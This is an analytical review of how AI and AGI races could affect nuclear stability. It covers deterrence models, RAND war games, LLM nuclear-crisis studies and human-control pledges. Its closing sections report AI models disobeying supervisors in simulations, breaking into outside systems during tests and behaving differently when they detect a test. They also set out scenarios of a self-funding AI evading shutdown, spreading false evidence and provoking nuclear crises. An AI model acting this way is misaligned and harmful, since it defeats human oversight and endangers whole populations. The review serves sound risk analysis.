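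Tan calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to share to remove the incentive to deploy AGI too soon. With *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, the loser's share would have to be about 50 per cent if AGI had a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and still 33 per cent if that chance were 99 per cent. But a state that had won so much power could stop sharing at any time, which is the commitment problem again. As a partial remedy, Mueller suggests choosing benefits that both sides keep receiving and that either can withdraw if the other breaks the agreement.

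## Is uncertainty about AGI more dangerous than AGI itself?

A leader deciding whether to attack a rival's AI programme has to guess what that programme will achieve. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that such guesses matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress towards AGI. A government that believes its rival will soon be capable of a reliable disarming strike will act on that belief, even though such a strike may be impossible, as Fearon thinks.

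Mueller isn't especially alarmed by this. Leaders mostly avoid war when they know the risks are large, and Mueller sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI than in others, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Many people are telling them that it does. AI companies have a strong incentive to talk up AGI to attract investment, and the US government has little influence on the discussion by comparison. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival is nervous.

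Uncertainty can also deter an attack, since a state that can't be sure of destroying every enemy submarine has good reason not to attack any of them. But the attacker and the target react differently to the same uncertainty. If both think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new AI system reveals the location of every missile submarine the target has, the attacker will rightly consider the chance of success far too low to justify a strike, while the target may still consider the risk too high to accept.

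### From fear to a shorter fuse

A frightened government can make a nuclear rivalry less stable in several steps:

1. It builds more weapons so that more of them will survive an attack. Its rival sees the arsenal growing and builds more too.
2. It puts more forces on alert, which to outsiders can look like preparation for an attack.
3. It adopts launch on warning, or gives commanders authority in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital.
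4. Its leaders then have only minutes to judge a warning. Horowitz notes that people under time pressure tend to rely on fast, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking.
5. Its rival knows all this, worries about a launch by mistake, and has more reason to consider striking first.

Each of these steps could happen even if the feared AI didn't work. Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm anyone, concedes in a footnote that developments in missile defence or targeting might still cause more arms racing and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also mentions changing perceptions of power as a possible cause of inadvertent escalation.

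Some of the steps are much more dangerous than others. Sending another submarine to sea and adopting launch on warning both protect the deterrent, but only launch on warning does so by leaving leaders less time to think. Horowitz adds that AI could restore some of that time by recognising a real launch sooner.

The Soviet Union partly followed this pattern in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The United States was not preparing one. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, in an exercise called Able Archer, some Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war.

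### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling analysed the last of these steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly. Either may still shoot, because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Two nuclear states, East and West, can get into the same position. Suppose each loses nothing if neither attacks and 100 if the other strikes first. If it strikes first, it loses a smaller amount, *F*, because its attack destroys some of the weapons that would have hit it. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first and so expects to lose (*F* + 100)/2.

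A state that puts the chance of an attack at *q* expects to lose 100*q* by waiting and *F*(1 − *q*) + *q*(*F* + 100)/2 by striking. Striking therefore looks better when *q* is greater than 2*F*/(100 + *F*).

| Loss a state expects if it strikes first (*F*) | Chance of enemy attack above which striking looks better |
|---|---|
| 100 (no advantage) | None |
| 40 | 57% |
| 10 | 18% |

Now suppose that new AI tools persuade both governments that whoever strikes first will lose only 10.

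1. West has no plan to attack. East can't be sure of this and puts the chance at 20 per cent.
2. East expects to lose 20 by waiting and 19 by striking, so striking looks slightly better.
3. West works this out. It still doesn't want a war, but it now expects East to attack, so it prefers to strike first as well.
4. East's fear had no basis at the start, but it is now correct.

If both governments had expected to lose 40 by striking first, East would have waited despite its fear. The result depends only on what the two governments believe, so it is the same even if the AI tools don't work.

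Real leaders don't calculate this finely, and they can telephone each other. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war over Cuba at between one in three and even, and neither side attacked. In the example, waiting at those odds makes sense if striking first would still mean a loss of 40. Such restraint would be much less reliable if both sides thought they would lose only 10 by striking first.

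### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than AGI's arrival. Kreps starts from what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst. They can count missiles, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in code, data and private computers. Kreps therefore thinks fast progress would be safer than slow progress if rivals can observe it.

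Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. If rivals' systems simulated crises using compatible methods, leaders on each side could see how the other might interpret a move. Kreps thinks AI's tendency to produce similar outputs, which people criticize in writing and art, would be an advantage if it made rivals' forecasts agree. Kreps acknowledges, though, that systems with the same flawed assumptions could make misperceptions worse.

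Kreps's main historical evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty accompanied crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, but this evidence is mixed. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than Washington had feared. This calmed the Americans, who then publicly announced their superiority. A year later Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. Clear information about an imbalance doesn't reassure the side that is behind. Relations became steadier later in the 1960s, but by then both countries had secure second-strike forces as well as better information about each other, so it is hard to say how much the information contributed.

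Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Two years before Brundage wrote, AI companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine one. The three leading companies all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects governments to face the same pressure as they automate warfare. Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up talks between their militaries, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage's list of possible crises includes a "flash war" that automated systems escalate before anyone can intervene.

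Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. If AGI is 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps expects, the period of uncertainty could last a generation, and it makes sense to want it shorter. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Brundage forecasts, there is very little time to cut. Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and company disclosures. Brundage agrees that outsiders can estimate computing power fairly well, but points out that they can't tell from this who controls the computers, what is running on them or how efficient the algorithms are.

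Kreps and Brundage also have different systems in mind. Kreps means a forecasting system, whereas Brundage means software that can solve a very wide range of problems, which might include breaking into a network or designing a pathogen.

Kreps and Brundage agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kreps favours speed only if transparency comes with it, and Brundage wants safety standards that outsiders can verify. The main question is whether a race makes countries more open. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could end up at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. This considerably weakens the case for acceleration, because governments can speed up on their own but need their rivals' cooperation to make the race transparent.

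### What 2025 and 2026 suggest

So far, events fit Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's forecast of 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That date was too early, but AI's progress in both fields in 2026 makes Kreps's forecast look much harder to defend than it did when it was made.

Brundage's warnings about war are still mostly untested. There is no public evidence, for example, that automated systems hurried India and Pakistan when they fought in May 2025. But militaries do face pressure to automate. Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise, set in 2027, in which an enemy's AI launched cyberattacks that adapted to the army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, an adviser to the army secretary, asked whether the amount of human involvement should vary with the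 situation.

The transparency that Kreps assumes exists only in part, because published test scores cover only the models that companies have released.

Visible progress hasn't calmed people much either. In July 2026, Congressman Michael McCaul said at a war game for lawmakers that his committee had heard about "the amount of destruction that Mythos can do" in the wrong hands (Defense One, 2026). CSIS's *Red Kraken*, about an exercise held that month, interprets a speech by Xi Jinping as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. The speech cast China as the leader of a new global AI order.

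Chinese officials would probably describe the speech differently. Kreps could fairly cite this as an example of the misreading that makes the present period dangerous. But both the speech and the models China had released were public. Better information about a rival's technology may do little to show how the rival intends to use it.

### Learning how far to trust a machine

Horowitz approaches the problem through experience. People's trust in a new technology often goes through three stages:

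1. Automation bias. People expect more of the technology than it can do and stop checking its work.
2. The trust gap. After failures and disappointments, they trust it less than it deserves, even though it has improved.
3. Calibration. With experience, their expectations come to match its real performance.

Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when completely reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, overconfidence in the Patriot air defence system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. The trust gap also does harm. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading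 weapons although better rifles were available, which probably hurt their army's performance.

Automation bias might lead a missile-warning officer to believe a false alarm, while a trust gap might lead the officer to ignore software that could have exposed one. Horowitz considers the automation bias stage more dangerous. A slight trust gap may even be useful, because an officer who somewhat distrusts a good system will keep checking it.

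Horowitz views the speed of AI progress differently from both Kreps and Brundage. Rapid progress may make warning systems reliable sooner, while militaries probably won't deploy AI if it improves slowly. The worst case is progress impressive enough to persuade militaries to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

The model is a rough guide at best. Horowitz chose the historical examples to illustrate its stages, so they don't test the model. Horowitz also admits that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through the cycle. An early accident can also make an organisation abandon a technology before anyone learns to use it well.

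### What weaker nuclear powers might do

American policy fits Horowitz's prediction that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and the air force general in charge of bombers wanted the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew because of its nuclear mission. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has pursued the Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

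Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation even more tempting. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces supports this. It calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, though it doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would give the order.

North Korea may have another motive. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their soldiers and might welcome an algorithm that can't refuse an order. This second motive makes the prediction hard to test, because the United States, Britain and France are both confident in their deterrents and democratic. China complicates both explanations, since it is an autocracy that has long worried about its second-strike capability, yet Xi joined Biden in the 2024 agreement on human control.

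If Horowitz is right, an American boast about finding mobile missiles could make North Korea more likely to automate its response, whether or not the boast was true. Horowitz also expects insecure states to be less willing to sign agreements on human control, so these agreements might mostly bind the states least likely to break them.

### Does the model extend to AGI?

Horowitz's prediction about second strikes could also hold for AGI, because it depends more on what governments fear than on the details of the technology. The life cycle is harder to extend to AGI, because calibration takes practice with a system that stays much the same. If officers need two years to learn a system's weaknesses and a new version replaces it every six months, they will never catch up. Even with today's AI, nobody can train a warning system on a large set of real nuclear attacks.

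In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, expects the performance of new military technologies to be highly uncertain at first and any advantage to be short-lived, because rivals copy it or find a counter. Governments would then face a new period of uncertainty with each technology. If advantages are brief, a threatened state has some reason to wait out its rival's advantage, but the rival has a reason to use it before it disappears.

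A bigger problem is that the life cycle describes trust in one's own AI, while the fear that threatens nuclear stability is about a rival's AI, which a government can't test and may never see fail. The government has to rely on spies, boasts and articles such as Bracken's, which claims that AI, combined with other technologies, makes it possible to track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles.

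Bracken compares this to the phone apps that car insurers use to learn where, when and how badly their customers drive. The comparison doesn't work very well, because drivers install the app themselves in return for a discount, while missile crews try to hide. It is even weaker for submarines. A planner in Moscow might see these weaknesses too, but would still have to wonder about secret American programmes.

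### Rehearsing the day after

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes role-playing exercises that RAND has used to try to learn how officials might reason in a crisis over AGI. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator gives them a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what to recommend, then learn how the crisis has developed and discuss it again. A notetaker records what they say throughout.

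RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 simulation sessions in the first year or so, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The method has spread to Europe, where Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

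The *Robot Insurgency* scenario shows most clearly how uncertainty affects decisions. Fifty people played it in four sessions. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

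Before they had this answer, players considered responses that were incompatible:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

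A wrong guess could therefore have started a confrontation with the country whose help they needed most. Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to respond more aggressively. But they looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing before any crisis began.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called *Two Moonshots*, in which players hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks the government for support. The players had to judge whether these claims were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to recommend aggressive steps, which would have meant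 bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All the players received the same facts about the technology, so their different recommendations support Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI can drive policy.

Girven describes the purpose of the games as "not prediction but preparedness", and they can't support much more than that. They help reveal which questions informed people ask and which judgements their advice depends on, but not how often real governments would choose each option. RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI, the players had two hours and nothing at stake, and the designers decided what the AI could do. China appears only in the script, so the games leave out the reciprocal part of Schelling's fear. Neither of these scenarios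 is built around a threat to a nuclear arsenal.

In another game, *Intelligence Rising*, teams represent several governments, including China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This is worrying, though it could reflect changes in the players' expectations or in the game.

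Smith and colleagues suggest that future sessions of *Robot Insurgency* might let players identify the attacker quickly. If RAND randomly assigned players to that version or the original, it could test whether uncertainty itself makes their advice more aggressive.

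## What happens to escalation when AI systems advise leaders or act on their own?

In RAND's games, people played the advisers and the AI was part of the scripted scenario. Other researchers have instead asked AI models what a nuclear-armed leader should do. How much the answers matter depends on the AI's role. A person can overrule an adviser, but a system with delegated authority may act before anyone can stop it. An AI that defies its operators, or has none, could draw two states into a crisis that neither started.

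### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The best-known of these experiments comes from King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

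1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had acted more aggressively.
5. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident" that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

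The models chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored the options from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). Returning to the positions held before the crisis scored 0, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a threat against major cities 850. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

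In 95 per cent of the games at least one side reached 450, and in 76 per cent at least one reached 850. All-out nuclear war, at 1,000, happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by raising GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950. No model chose any of the eight options below zero, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

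| Model | Games at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above | Games at 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It reached 450 in only 17 per cent of the games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it almost too cautious. Payne suspects that its training taught it to avoid harmful actions up to a threshold, and that the prospect of certain defeat could push it past that threshold. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

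### What the rules rewarded

These results attracted a lot of press coverage. AI Frontiers quotes a New York Post headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and accepts it as accurate. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't support that comparison.

The rules also favoured escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The two sides destroyed each other only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. A model that launched alone could win outright, because the game gave its victim no secure second strike, such as submarines that would fire back the next day.

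The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both sides learned that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant "certain destruction". In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything. A person who took these instructions seriously might have escalated too.

The 95 per cent figure may also be a little high. Payne labels everything from 450 upwards as nuclear use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side that only threatened to use nuclear weapons could be counted as having used them.

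The rules don't explain everything, because all three models played under them and behaved quite differently. It is still odd that none of them ever offered even a symbolic concession. Accidents also add to the risk of escalation. If a state stays at 950 for five turns with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each turn, it has a 41 per cent chance of ending up in all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice escalated far enough that an accident caused one.

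### 380,000 answers

A second project, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested models on single decisions instead of playing out a crisis. This collaboration between CSIS and the company Scale AI used 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries into each scenario and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times.

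In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

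The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. On average, the models gave nuclear answers 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised its share of nuclear answers by at most eight percentage points.

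The inconsistency is probably the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a system as an adviser. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a given question, and five officials each ask it once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. That official may not know that others got different advice.

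The benchmark doesn't compare the models' answers with human ones either. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The multiple-choice format also restricted the models' answers. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

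### One model, three results

Both studies and a third tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared across all three. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against a state without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would guarantee victory, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality.

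| Study | What GPT-5.2 decided | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Many turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached 450 or above in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless rival | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

Part of the difference arises because one figure is per turn and the other is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in 28 per cent of such games, which is still less than half of 64 per cent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how each study set up the question. None of these numbers measures how "hawkish" GPT-5.2 is in general.

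Language affected how often some models launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning Touchent's game, it launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model was told to reason in. The model launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. But five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

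A real AI adviser would work with classified reports, a long set of instructions and human colleagues, and its users would hope that it did not treat the situation as a game. Touchent called the exercise an academic game partly because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that plays a ruthless general in a game may be following the conventions of the genre, so its choices there may not show how it would advise a real leader.

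The results are even harder to apply to stronger models. Newer versions have replaced all three models in Payne's study. The three studies tested successive versions of Claude Sonnet, but each study used a different test, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. If so, a future model might score well on a nuclear benchmark because it recognised the test.

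A warning about testing seems likely to apply to newer models too. A deadline, a change of language, a different country or simply asking again could change their advice, and nobody has shown that they are free of this problem.

### Could AI make leaders better informed?

AI advice could instead prevent wars that start from misunderstanding. Rendall and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic, list several ways this could happen. For example, AGI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement, and it could help monitor arms control agreements. Kreps argues that compatible forecasting systems would help rivals understand each other. Quicker warning could also give leaders more time, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also mentions.

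Payne's games offer some support for this hope. The models were fairly good at predicting one another's moves, and Claude's predictions were off by an average of only 85 points on the scale. But they mispredicted the most consequential moves. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but then predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 chose an extreme escalation, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne observes that models often identified the danger and still forecast restraint.

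Giving both sides the same adviser didn't reliably limit escalation either. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game ran for all 40 turns. This is weak evidence because each system played itself only once and the scenarios differed, but it suggests that the outcome depends on which system the two sides share.

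AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow AI advice against their own judgement, because people who reach the top of politics are self-confident. That sounds right about the final decision, but a president usually chooses from a short list of options after a briefing, and other people prepare both. If AI helps prepare them, it can influence the decision without the president ever consulting it. Better AI might make the briefing more accurate, or it might add to the overload that Slovic and Lin fear.

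### Perimeter and the officer on watch

Delegation means that a government authorises a machine to act without waiting for a person. The nearest precedent in nuclear history is the Soviet Perimeter system. According to most of the accounts that Horowitz summarises, it would have worked like this:

1. Sensors detect signs of a nuclear attack.
2. The system alerts the General Staff and waits for a response.
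3. If no response comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders.
4. It fires communication rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

Experts disagree about the details of Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" nuclear launch system, and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In one account, the system itself determines whether the leadership is dead. It could be wrong, because a broken communications link and a destroyed headquarters both produce silence.

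Perimeter was also stabilising in one respect, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Payne cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. This makes delegation to such systems tempting for a state that fears others won't believe its threats.

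The case for keeping people involved usually starts with Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in September 1983. The system reported only five missiles, and Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. He relied on his understanding of what a war would look like, which wasn't in the satellite data. Horowitz points out that an AI warning system would be trained only on simulated attacks, and that an enemy or a third party might be able to fool it.

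Better AI could still make false alarms much rarer. Whether it made war by mistake rarer would depend on what happened to the officer, as some invented numbers show:

| Warning system | False alarms | False alarms the officer catches | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system with an officer | One in 10,000 nights | 99% | One in 1 million nights |
| AI without an officer | One in 1 million nights | None | One in 1 million nights |
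| AI with an officer who trusts it too much | One in 1 million nights | 50% | One in 2 million nights |
| AI with a sceptical officer | One in 1 million nights | 99% | One in 100 million nights |

In this example, the AI produces one-hundredth as many false alarms, but a government loses that entire benefit if it removes the officer. Keeping an officer who no longer questions the AI is only slightly better.

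Horowitz also suggests that most governments won't go this far, because leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. The most likely exceptions are, again, states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers reports that a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Secret projects might not appear in such requests, but the finding fits a system in which the head of the Communist Party keeps sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

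### What the pledges cover

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* records that the United States repeated its commitment in February 2026, when a defence official told The Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop.

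The nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept a broader obligation. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed in December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and the other three abstained (China, India and Pakistan).

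The wording may explain part of this. The national pledges are about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution, as quoted by the United Nations, demands human control and oversight of the whole NC3 system, which covers far more. The pledges offer the least protection in the rest of that system, because a president with eight minutes to decide and false information about an attack would still be the one making the decision. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports warnings from former military officials, among others, that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems on which leaders rely.

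SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that governments have no shared understanding of "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "meaningful human control". As the first two terms are usually used, a system with a human in the loop waits for approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it. In a crisis that lasts minutes, this difference could decide whether a weapon is fired.

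Compliance would also be hard to check, because a missile looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a computer gives the order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin acknowledges that international limits are hard to verify and recommends that states also restrict themselves. Lin adds that AI could strengthen human oversight, a possibility that people debating delegation tend to overlook.

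### Where the Pentagon is using AI

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit the argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* and say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on some of them, such as protecting command networks from cyberattack, but is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp see modest progress on human control and call China's 2024 agreement with the United States a valuable first step.

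This is fairly reassuring about nuclear launch, but less so about how a conventional war might turn nuclear. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. If AI helped to choose targets at that rate in a war with China, and one in a thousand had a nuclear role that the planners had missed, American forces would strike about ten such targets in a month. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. This could happen without any machine having authority over a nuclear weapon or any government breaking its pledge.

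### AI that disobeys

The AI systems discussed so far did what their operators asked, even if the results were bad, but some experiments examine AI that disobeys. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Models with stronger reasoning abilities were not safer. These were also role-playing exercises, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

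Outside role-play, several AI models entered real computer systems belonging to other organisations during tests in 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on these incidents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. This weakens the assumption that AI does only what its operators intend, though none of it shows that an AI wants to start a war.

### Catalytic war

Nuclear strategists have long worried that a third party could start a war between two nuclear powers. In a catalytic war, the third party deliberately draws them into conflict or worsens an existing crisis because it expects to benefit. It may want only a crisis, not a war. South Africa, for example, built a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s and planned to reveal them in an emergency so that Western governments would feel compelled to intervene.

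The third party in this literature is usually a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda proposes that it could be a "self-sovereign" AI, meaning a system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. Such a system might earn money from online work or steal it from poorly protected banks, then rent computers in many places, which would make it much harder to shut down than a model in a known data centre.

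Such an AI wouldn't need access to nuclear weapons. Panda suggests several other things it could do:

- It could pay criminals or militias to start violence on a disputed border between nuclear states.
- It could pose as an online analyst, build up a reputation for accuracy, and then publish false evidence during a crisis that one side had moved its warheads.
- It could break into weakly protected networks and send false messages from one government to the other.
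- If two rivals were both trying to restrict the computers it ran on, it could stage a cyberattack on one and make the other look responsible.

AI Frontiers claims that AI won't start a nuclear war, on the grounds that leaders are unwilling to hand over their authority. Panda's scenarios could happen even if leaders keep that authority, because they only require leaders to believe something false. AI Frontiers itself notes that AI-generated images have already misled the leaders of nuclear powers.

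Even if a government discovered the AI, it might wrongly suspect during a crisis that its rival was secretly controlling the system. The players in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise faced much the same problem.

Panda accepts that the plausibility of these scenarios is debatable. As far as the public record shows, no AI yet supports itself in this way, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence for only one of the abilities it would need, breaking into outside systems. The motive is also uncertain, because an AI that depended on data centres and power stations would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war that would destroy them. But it could still start a limited crisis for its own benefit and lose control of it. South Africa, which didn't want a nuclear war either, posed the same danger.

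### Deterring something without a country

An AI with no territory or population has no cities for a nuclear-armed state to threaten. It might value its computers, its money, its continued operation or whatever goal it is pursuing. Nuclear weapons would be almost useless for threatening these things, because a government would have to find them first, and they might be in rented data centres in a dozen countries, including its own.

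Destroying the AI would be like hunting submarines, since missing one copy is enough to fail. If a government had a 95 per cent chance of eliminating each of 100 independent copies, its chance of eliminating them all would be 0.6 per cent. The AI could therefore have something like a secure second-strike capability, while the humans trying to stop it might have nothing to threaten it with. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could also gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems, which would allow it to deter humans.

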